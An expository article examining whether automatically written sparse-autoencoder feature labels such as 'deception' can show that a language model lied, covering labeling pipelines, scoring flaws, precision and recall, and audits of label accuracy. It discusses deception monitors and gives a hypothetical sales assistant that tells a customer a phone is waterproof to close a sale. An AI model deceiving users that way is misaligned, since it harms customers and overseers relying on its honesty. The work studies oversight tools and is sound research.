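# Automatically generated labels of sparse-autoencoder features as evidence that a language model was deceiving

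## How a sparse-autoencoder feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity, a dense array of numbers, as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers call these components features. Many respond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or sarcastic praise. A feature usually has a label that describes it in a few words. Because a large SAE has millions of features, another language model generally writes the labels.

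How well a feature's label supports a claim that a model was deceiving depends a good deal on where the label came from. A feature labeled "deception and betrayal" may be active while a model gives a false answer, which looks like evidence that the model was lying. Such evidence would be useful because reading the output alone is not enough. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* points out that a model's output may look harmless while the reasoning behind it is not.

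### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took them from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took them from five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

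Most neurons, the individual numbers in a model's activations, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond in contexts that can differ greatly from one another (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

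It has two parts. The encoder takes the vector of activations at one token, $\mathbf{x}$, and computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$. The function ReLU turns every negative result into zero, and a feature fires at a token when its strength there is above zero. The whole list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, is the sparse code. From that code the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations:

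$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training adjusts all these quantities so as to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

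The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The term after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths and is scaled by $\lambda$. Without it, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features at once. The penalty includes the length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. TopK, a variant from Gao and colleagues, instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone.

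Neither version of the loss refers to any concept, such as bridges or lies. Training the SAE produces a table of directions, each with an index number but no name.

The smaller SAEs in Gemma Scope, the set Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models, have 16,384 features, and some larger ones have about 131,000. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues has 33,554,432, though about 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 fire. This SAE's reconstruction accounts for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so as much as a third may lie outside every feature and therefore have no label. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by their SAE of 16 million features, its predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

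### From passages to a label

Automatic labeling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activated each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone, and the description was scored by how well the prediction matched the actual activity. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and that there was "a long way to go before these techniques can surface behaviors like dishonesty".

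Researchers applied the procedure to SAE features with few changes. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, published an open version that shows each step. They first ran the target model, the one whose activations they wanted to interpret, on ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a data set similar to the text on which developers train language models. The SAE turned the activations into feature strengths, and the software recorded where each feature fired and how strongly.

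The next step is to choose the passages. Paulo and colleagues found that using those on which a feature fires most strongly, the obvious choice, often gives concise labels that fit the strongest cases but miss the rest. They also found that drawing equally from ten bands of strength can give labels too broad to tell a reader much. They preferred a random sample from a wide range of strengths.

The labeling model, here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then receives a prompt containing 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The prompt marks the tokens on which the feature fires and lists their activation strengths after each passage. The model writes a short description of what the passages have in common, which the software stores as the feature's label. It works from these excerpts, without access to the target model's weights or the rest of the SAE.

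Last, a scoring model receives the label without the feature's record and has to work out where the feature fires. The result is an explanation score, and there are several ways to obtain one:

- In simulation, the method of the 2023 neuron work, the scoring model predicts a strength for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the true ones.
- In detection it receives whole passages and decides which of them make the feature fire.
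- In fuzzing it receives passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlights are in the right places.

The public directory Neuronpedia tests a label on 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. Its fuzzing score is the average of the share of firing passages that the scoring model accepts and the share of non-firing passages that it rejects. If the model accepts 80 of the firing passages and rejects 90 of the others, the label scores 0.85. Guessing would score about 0.5. A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

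The method has spread largely because it is cheap. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with a Llama model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Recent pipelines work in much the same way. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) give Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, ten excerpts per feature and ask for a description of at most 20 words. The same model then checks the description against 50 documents.

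### Where readers meet the labels

Most people who consult a label look it up on Neuronpedia instead of generating it themselves. The website lets visitors search across 50 million features and similar components from many models. They can type a word to find the features whose labels are closest to it in meaning, or enter a text to see which features fire on it. Each feature's page shows its label, the passages on which it fires most strongly, how often it fires, and the words it makes more likely in the model's output.

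Two methods produced the deception labels quoted below from Neuronpedia. The older is OpenAI's 2023 procedure, as adapted by Johnny Lin. The newer one shows the labeling model 24 tokens around each of the feature's strongest activations, along with the ten words the feature most promotes. When Neuronpedia introduced an earlier version of the newer method, it said that labels help readers grasp a feature quickly without going through its passages, but that they are often inaccurate.

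In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wanted to watch for lying in Gemma models, so they searched Neuronpedia for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". The search selected features by their labels alone and returned features with labels like "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech".

Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at the bank Barclays, built a monitor that reads SAE features before an AI agent acts (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). They report that a classifier on the raw activations predicts better, but they keep the SAE because features with readable labels give an auditor something to inspect.

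### One feature and its names

Feature 24580545 in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE shows how a label is based on passages of text. The researchers ran the SAE over two public text collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and ranked the inputs by how strongly they activated the feature. They print five of the top twenty, most of which appear to be dialogue from films or novels. In one, a speaker has been "biding my time to seek the perfect moment for revenge". In another, a speaker complains that the army is not yet strong enough and that "we must put up with this humiliation". A third is about a man who kept quiet for nearly ten years.

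The main text of the paper names this feature "Biding time / hiding strength", which fits the five printed passages well. An appendix lists it under the heading "Deception and social manipulation", with a longer description that includes "pretending to be something you're not until the right moment". Claude wrote most of the descriptions in that appendix and people wrote some, but the list does not mark which are which. A reader who saw only the heading would take this for a deception feature, but the passages show people waiting for revenge or for reinforcements, and nobody in them states a falsehood.

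A feature can also have several labels. On Neuronpedia, feature 5593 in the ninth layer of Gemma 2 9B has three, each from a different labeling model: "words and phrases related to deception and dishonesty", "deception and trickery", and "deceive, trick, mislead". These labels are consistent with each other and with the words that the feature promotes ("trick", "tricked", "deceive"). The feature fires on 0.392% of tokens in a sample of about three million, or about 12,000 tokens.

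For other features, the two models' labels differ. For one feature of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 'instances of the word "lying"', while GPT-4o mini wrote "instances and discussions of dishonesty or deception". For another feature of the same SAE, GPT-4o mini described occurrences of the word "lies", while GPT-3.5 Turbo described falsehoods and deceiving statements. Whether a feature is labeled as tracking a word, a topic or an act can therefore depend on which model wrote the label.

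The words a feature promotes do not always help either. Feature 240 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B has two labels about betrayal and deception, but the words it promotes most include "them", "someone", "Dr" and "Mr".

Later releases have larger dictionaries and use passages from different text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* covers the whole Gemma 3 family. One of its components, from a set of about 262,000, is labeled "deception, lying, dishonesty". This component belongs to a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Neuronpedia drew the component's passages from two collections of chat conversations, whereas its pages for Gemma 2 use general text from the Pile.

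### What counts as deception

DeLeeuw and colleagues collect three definitions of deception from earlier work. Park and colleagues define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Ward and colleagues require intention, and also that the deceiver not believe what it communicates. Verma and colleagues define it as a departure from factual truth that serves a goal. Because belief is hard to attribute to a language model, DeLeeuw and colleagues leave it out and judge only whether the output misrepresents reality, misleads strategically or hides what it ought to disclose. Their definition is easy to apply to a transcript, but it leaves open what went on inside the model, which SAE features are supposed to help show.

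Strategic deception is behavior in which a model states something false to reach a goal, even though its other behavior shows it can tell the statement is false. Deceptive cognition is internal processing that represents a statement as false or misleading and helps produce it for that reason.

A sales assistant built on a language model might tell a customer that a phone is waterproof, even though it isn't according to the assistant's product sheet, and close the sale. When an engineer asks the same question, the assistant answers correctly. If it gave the customer the false answer to make the sale, this is strategic deception, and the transcripts and the assistant's instructions can provide strong evidence of it without anyone examining the model's internals. If the assistant had instead misread the sheet, the customer would hear the same sentence, but there would be no deceptive cognition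 behind it. A deception feature would be valuable if it could distinguish these two cases.

### Four claims between the label and the lie

A feature labeled "deception" fires when its activation, one of many thousands, is above zero at some token. Four claims have to be true before we can conclude from this measurement that the model was deceiving, which is a conclusion about both what the model did and why.

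1. The label fits the text on which the feature fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) puts the strict version for neurons: the neuron activates on all the inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. This has two halves. When the feature fires, the text should concern deception, and when the text concerns deception, the feature should fire. Templeton and colleagues measured the former for a few simple features, under the name of specificity, and reported more difficulty in measuring the latter.

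2. The feature responds to the model's own lying, and not only to text about lying. During labeling the target model merely processes documents that already exist. A model also has to process the concept of deception when it summarises a spy novel, explains what perjury is or declines to write a scam email, and it may do all of these honestly. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Their example passages include none of the human-and-assistant dialogue on which Anthropic trains Claude to converse.

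3. It does so reliably enough. The feature has to fire on a good share of the model's lies and stay silent on nearly all of its honest statements. How good is good enough depends on how common lies are. Take an imaginary feature that fires on 90% of lies and on 1% of honest statements, in a model that lies once in a thousand statements. Of a million statements, 1,000 are lies and 900 of those set it off, but so do 9,990 honest ones. Only about one firing in twelve would then mark a lie.

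4. The feature takes part in producing the falsehood. A feature might fire on every lie and still be a bystander, in that the false answer would have come out the same without it. Templeton and colleagues allow that a feature could respond consistently to something and then have no function. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats this as a separate reading of a label, on which the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, and tests it by intervention. With SAE features the usual intervention is steering: researchers raise or lower the feature's strength while the model runs and look for a change in the output. Deceptive cognition, as defined above, requires this causal part, because processing that only accompanies a false statement has not helped to produce it.

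## Why a well-scored label can still be wrong

Of the four claims, only the claim that a label fits the text is routinely checked. Many pipelines publish an explanation score with each label, but a high score does not show that the label describes what makes the feature fire. A label can score close to the maximum while covering far more than the feature responds to. In other cases, the problem is the feature itself, and no short label would be right.

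### How the score works

In the original simulation score from OpenAI, GPT-4 predicted each neuron's strengths on ten passages. Five of them contained the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly, and five came at random from the text on which OpenAI had trained the target model. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true strengths, over the tokens of all ten passages together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out in full; with a single index $t$ for all the tokens, it is

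$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

where $a_t$ is the true strength at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted strength, and the bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth. Their scale doesn't matter: if GPT-4 had made every prediction ten times larger, $r$ would be the same.

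A typical feature is inactive on nearly every token, so the correlation depends mostly on whether a few predicted peaks match a few real ones. Nearly all the real peaks are in the five top passages. The five random passages are meant to catch labels that predict activation where there is none, but they can do so only if one of them contains text that fits the label without activating the feature. This rarely happens when the label describes something uncommon.

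### Two labels that are too broad

Huang and colleagues work through an invented case in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", where the label correctly predicts firing. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages contain it, the probability of drawing at least one is

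$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

Suppose that one passage in a thousand mentions 2001. The label then gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. But in a test made from the label, with "2000" in half the examples and "2001" in the other half, the neuron would not activate on the examples containing "2001".

In the other standard example, Leo Gao, then on the OpenAI team, found a real neuron that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later reported that a label covering every use of the word "stop" still scores high.

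A label's score can stay high even when the test passages include a case the label gets wrong. Suppose there are ten passages of 64 tokens, five top passages and five random ones. Each top passage contains one "don't stop", and the neuron fires equally strongly on each. If the random passages contain no "stop", the label "stop" scores 1. If one of them mentions a bus stop, the label predicts six peaks where there are five, and the correlation falls to about 0.91. A reader who saw that score would hardly suspect that the label leaves out the "don't".

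Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. They also found it extremely expensive to test for with GPT-4 as the simulator. As a first attempt, they used a cheaper method that describes a feature by short token sequences with wildcards. This method can capture a phrase like "don't stop", but it is poorly suited to a concept like deception, which has no fixed wording.

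A deception label could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a feature fires only where a character in a story betrays an ally. The labeling model reads a few dozen such passages and writes "deception". Random web text is mostly recipes, match reports and product pages, so five draws rarely include a false alibi or a forged invoice. The label scores well, and nobody learns that the feature does not fire on forged invoices.

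Detection and fuzzing, which take less compute than simulation and have largely replaced it, have a similar bias, according to EleutherAI, whose researchers developed both. EleutherAI also wrote that random counterexamples are only a weak test of a label's breadth. In its experiments, the scoring model "utterly" failed to recognise passages with the marks on the wrong tokens. It proposed drawing the counterexamples from features with similar directions, so that the non-firing passages resemble the firing ones. It also proposed having a model write new sentences that fit the label, then checking whether the feature fires on them. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels, with ten sentences for each, a significant fraction of the labels did not yield sentences on which their features fired. It acknowledged that this might be partly due to the model that wrote the sentences.

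### Precision and recall change places

Two measures separate the ways in which a label can miss. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the feature fires, and $C$ the set of inputs that fit the label. Then

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad\qquad \text{label recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}$$

Label precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature, and label recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label. Huang and colleagues use these definitions, counting a feature as active when its activation is above zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the same definitions for neurons, stated as probabilities.

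Researchers test a label by treating it as a prediction of where the feature will fire, and they score that prediction on precision and recall. An investigator who watches a deception feature reasons in the opposite direction, using the feature's firing to predict deception. The two quantities stay the same, but what was the label's recall is now the feature's precision, and vice versa.

| Quantity | Name when grading the label | Name when using the feature as a detector |
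|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs on which the feature fires, the share that fit the label | Label recall | Precision |
| Of the inputs that fit the label, the share on which the feature fires | Label precision | Recall |

Anyone who thinks of a feature as a lie detector can therefore confuse precision with recall when reading a paper on label quality. The imaginary feature that fired on 90% of a model's rare lies has a label precision of 0.9 but a label recall of only about 0.08. Label recall is the figure that matters to someone accused of lying because the feature fired, since it is the share of firings that occurred on lies.

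Oikarinen and colleagues show why neither measure is enough alone, using pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the three pets. The label "animal" has a label recall of 1, because everything that sets off the neuron is an animal, but a label precision of only 0.5, because the neuron fires on just three of the six animals. The label "dog" has a label precision of 1 but a label recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat. Only "pet" scores 1 on both measures.

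They then ran two simple tests on 18 measures. One test replaces the correct label with one that covers a random half of the right inputs, and the other replaces it with one that covers too many inputs. A usable measure should give a lower score in both tests. Five measures passed, including ordinary correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall. Correlation failed when it was computed on the usual mixture of top and random passages. Label recall alone also failed. People measure only label recall when they look at a feature's strongest passages and ask whether the label fits, which is how a visitor to Neuronpedia is likely to check a label.

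The usual scores lean toward label recall, which is the detector's precision, so a high score is some evidence that a feature is right when it fires. The neuron labeled "2000 and 2001" is an example. It fires only when one of those years appears, though it misses half the cases. For a deception feature, an investigator should give this evidence little weight, for two reasons.

 

Label recall is the share of a feature's activations that fit its label. The simulation score samples it where the feature activates most strongly, but a monitor usually counts any activation above zero. EleutherAI found that weaker activations tend to have less to do with a feature's apparent meaning, so the score leaves out the doubtful ones. Label recall also depends on the mix of text. If a feature activates on deceit in novels and on some quirk of customer-service dialogue, the label "deceit" would look excellent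 on a corpus full of novels but be useless in a call center.

Huang and colleagues measured both quantities on 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring labels, and F1 averaged only 0.56.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control experiment on the score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, then an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly.

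The researchers used the Pythia family of open models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each. These included the normal trained model, the model before its first training step, and versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of similar size, either keeping or also replacing the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and then scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

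In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored near chance. The trained and randomized versions differed more in the smaller models. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

SAE features from a random network probably score well because of structure already in the text. The network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, and a label naming the word predicts well when the feature fires. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens each feature fired on. The features of randomized models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained model's features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the trained model did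 have more abstract features, but the scores didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

A high score alone can't rule out that a feature with a deception label tracks only a word. A network with random weights could presumably still yield a feature that fires on the token "lie", with an accurate label and a high score, even though such a network can't deceive anyone.

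### Scoring a label without reading it

Chen asked how well a rule that ignored the label could score on the standard tests. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run used 20 passages where the feature fired and five where it did not, with some tokens marked.

The passages in which the feature fired were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the feature peaked on the middle token. Using only this layout, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

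Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. The 0.979 figure depends on a guess about the pipeline's random seed. With randomly placed marks on the non-firing passages, the rule scores 0.880, which isn't reliably better than the language models. But a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969 without any guess about their positions, because the non-firing passages had more marks on average (3.6, against 1.9 for the firing passages).

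Newer runs on Gemma 2 features use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the middle token is no longer a clue. Counting marks still scored 0.981 there, against 0.794 for the language models, though on only 27 runs and 12 features. Chen found that the current version of EleutherAI's code puts a mark in the same position in every non-firing passage. The code also tested each feature on 50 passages, ten of which the labeling model had already seen.

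OpenAI's original simulation data had a different flaw. The files list each neuron's five top passages first, and a rule that predicts firing throughout those five and nowhere else scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons. GPT-4 had scored 0.160 using the labels, and it can't have exploited the order of the passages because it didn't see it. A method can therefore outscore GPT-4 without identifying what the neuron responds to.

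It is unclear whether scoring models use such clues. In the few stored passages where the middle-token clue and the right answer disagreed, the models mostly gave the right answer, but there were only 16 such passages for each model. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model, on natural passages cut at random points, where position gives no clue to the answer. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features, so it was clearly using the labels. It ranked the features in fairly close to the same order as it had on the stored passages, so the published rankings of labels may be roughly right. But the level of a score can mislead, since even a score of 0.84 is not strong support for a label when counting marks would have earned 0.97.

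### When the fault lies in the feature

A label can also fail because the feature it describes has several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticizes the assumption that each neuron encodes only one concept, and proposes a method that can give one feature several descriptions. SAEs are meant to reduce this problem, but they don't eliminate it. A feature might fire on betrayal, card tricks and feints in football, and a label based on the passages that activate it most strongly would name whichever meaning dominated them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that neurons in image models had further roles that could not be seen from their highest activations alone.

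The opposite fault occurs when one concept is spread over several features. Some splits are sensible, as when one feature covers financial fraud and another covers marital infidelity, but others don't match any difference in meaning. In a related fault, which Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption, a feature seems to track a general concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature fires instead. For example, a general deception feature might not fire on any mention of forgery because a forgery feature does so instead. Someone who checked only the general feature could wrongly conclude that the text had nothing to do with deceit.

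In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that sorts such faults by their source. They applied it to 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the same layer as feature 240, whose two labels are about betrayal and deception. Each feature had labels from three models, and each label had three scores. The tool assigns each feature to one of five categories. The right-hand column gives imaginary cases for a feature labeled "deception".

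| Category | Meaning | Imaginary case |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels capture what the passages share | The feature fires wherever one person misleads another |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the spelling or form | It fires on words that begin with "dece", including "December" |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, field or tone | It fires on deceit only in film reviews |
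| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | Two passages about fraud stand among many unrelated ones |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | It fires on "deceit" and "deceive", while another feature fires on "deception" |

The labeling model causes syntax and context errors, which a better prompt might fix. Noise and incoherent splitting come from the SAE, so a new label won't fix them.

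One pair of features shows why splitting is hard to spot. Feature 13143 fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activates feature 13256 instead. The label for feature 13256 mentions references to "state" and is accurate. An expert noticed the problem only after reading the passages for both features side by side.

Three researchers with interpretability experience each used the tool for about two hours. They each sorted around a hundred features by hand, and a classifier sorted the rest based on their judgments. By this method, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained and 43 to 46% were noisy. Only 18 to 57 features showed incoherent splitting, but the tool checked for it only among features with fairly similar directions.

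Kim and colleagues also tried sorting features by scores alone, to see what the human readers added. Of the features that their reference set counted as noisy, this rule classified 58% as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The three experts' sessions classified 67 to 87% as noisy. However, one of the researchers made the reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so it is a considered opinion rather than an independent truth. The rule's cut-off was an average score of 0.35, which is below what guessing should earn, and a stricter one would presumably have let fewer noisy features through. The classifier's extended judgments also agreed poorly with the reference set, so the overall percentages are rough.

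In the sessions, one expert read the descriptions before the passages and three times accepted a label after first rejecting it. The other two formed their own idea from the passages first and showed no such tendency. Someone who looks up a feature and reads the label "deception and betrayal" first will probably find some betrayal in almost any dramatic passage.

### A topic or an act

Suppose that a feature has none of these faults: it has one meaning, it shares that meaning with no other feature, and the label "deception" fits every passage on which it fires. The label is still ambiguous, because the English word doesn't settle who is deceiving whom. Huang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a label as plain as "years between 2000 and 2003", where it's unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count, and remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations". With "deception"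 there are at least four possibilities:

- The text contains a word such as "deceive" or "liar".
- The text describes somebody deceiving somebody else, perhaps without any such word.
- The text is itself deceptive, like an email that pretends to come from a bank.
- The target model is producing a statement that it represents as false.

Only the last of these concerns something the model does. Web text of the kind used for labeling has many examples of the other three, but the passages used for labeling and scoring don't include the model's own false answers. The labels "stories about liars" and "stories about liars, and also the model's own lies" would therefore predict the same firing on all of these passages and get the same score.

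When OpenAI published the method, it acknowledged that the labels explain a neuron's behavior only as a function of the input text and leave out the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on periods would get the same label whether it helped the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. OpenAI also warned that because the labels describe only a correlation, even a high-scoring label could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. A model's false answer to a customer is unfamiliar text for a label made from novels and web pages.

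For instance, the sales assistant's false sentence about the waterproof phone does not mention lies or liars, so there is no reason to expect a feature that tracks deception as a topic to fire on it.

A feature that was active only when the model itself lied would rarely activate on web text, and the few passages that did activate it might have nothing obvious in common. The labeling model would then label it as something else or find no pattern. EleutherAI found a harmless feature that was hard to label for this reason. It activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks in which Llama found no pattern, and its role became clear only from the words it promoted, which were "her", "she" and "herself". A search for features with "deception" in their labels would miss a lying feature like this and return the ones that respond to stories about liars.

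A language model may use the same feature for reading about lies and for telling them. The labeling model can't determine this from web text, however many passages it reads, because the answer depends on what the feature does while the language model is lying.

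## How accurate labels are when tested

A direct way to test a label is to run the target model on text the labeling model never saw and compare where the feature fires with where the label implies it should. Several groups have done this since 2023. Their results range from fairly good to very poor and depend heavily on what each group counted as a success.

### The first audit, on neurons

The earliest large test was of labels for single neurons, not SAE features. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 labels (the top 0.6%) that had an explanation score of at least 0.8.

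For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers used these sentences to test whether the neuron fired where the label implied it would. To test the opposite direction, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

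On average, neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their labels (precision), and 50% of the text they fired on fit the label (recall), giving a mean F1 of 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a Wednesday music class and another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about shopping on Thursday. The labels carried some information, since F1 dropped to zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons.

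The correlation between a label's F1 and its explanation score was about -0.1, so a higher score did not indicate greater accuracy among these labels. This may be partly due to the narrow range of scores, since all 300 were between 0.8 and 1. Even so, OpenAI considered a label with a score of 0.8 to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because SAEs should give cleaner units than neurons and labeling models have improved a good deal since GPT-4.

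### Text written from the label

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on SAE features in *SAEExplainer*. They compared the labels on Neuronpedia with labels written by a model they had trained. In their main test, GPT-5.4 mini writes texts that fit a label, and the target model then processes those texts. Generative accuracy measures how reliably the texts make the feature fire. The table gives it on a scale of 0 to 100 for two layers of each target model.

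| Target model and layer | Default Neuronpedia labels (GPT-4o mini) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer A | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer B | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer A | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer B | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer A | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
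| Gemma 2 27B, layer B | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer's lead is not surprising, because its training rewarded labels whose generated texts activated the feature, which is close to what the test measures. The other three columns don't have this problem. They show that a stronger labeling model usually helps a lot and that the default labels did badly everywhere. Anyone looking up a Gemma 2 feature on Neuronpedia may well be reading a label written by GPT-4o mini.

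The same labels look better on He and colleagues' "input score", which measures how accurately a label describes the inputs that activate a feature. The default labels scored between 38 and 70, and Claude's scored between 42 and 86.

A sensible-looking label can completely fail to describe what makes a feature fire. Feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from this label, about a button in an HTML template, did not make the feature fire. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and parts of its library. A text written from that label made the feature fire at a strength of 135.5, above the highest strength Neuronpedia had on record, 80.6.

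GPT-5 labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". The feature did not fire on a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends", but it fired strongly on a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates". Presumably, several of the passages given to GPT-5 contained "Hates", and it wrongly based the label on the word's grammatical form.

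He and colleagues chose these cases to show their method at its best, so the cases give little evidence of how common such failures are. But a deception label could fail in the same way. A feature that fires on the title of one film about a con man could easily be labeled "deception", even though it would not fire on almost every other deception.

Labels can also be hard to tell apart. Among 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, He et al. measured how often features with very different directions had similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for the default labels and 6.7% for Claude's. A search for "deception" can therefore return several features that have nearly the same label but respond to different things.

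### Features that no label would fit

When a text written to match a feature's label fails to activate the feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may activate inconsistently. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separated these explanations by testing features without using their labels.

One test of feature sensitivity started with 15 short passages on which a feature fired. GPT-4.1 mini wrote ten more of the same kind, and the share of these new texts that activated the feature is its sensitivity. This in effect tests the feature with a label exact enough to produce texts that a reader couldn't tell from the originals, so sensitivity is roughly a ceiling on label precision. If a feature fires on only half of the texts that closely resemble its own passages, no wording of the label will raise label precision much above 0.5.

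Most features did well on the test in an SAE of about a million features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. But of the 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A reader would find the passages for these features clear and consistent, and would have no reason to suspect that each feature fails to activate on at least half of similar text.

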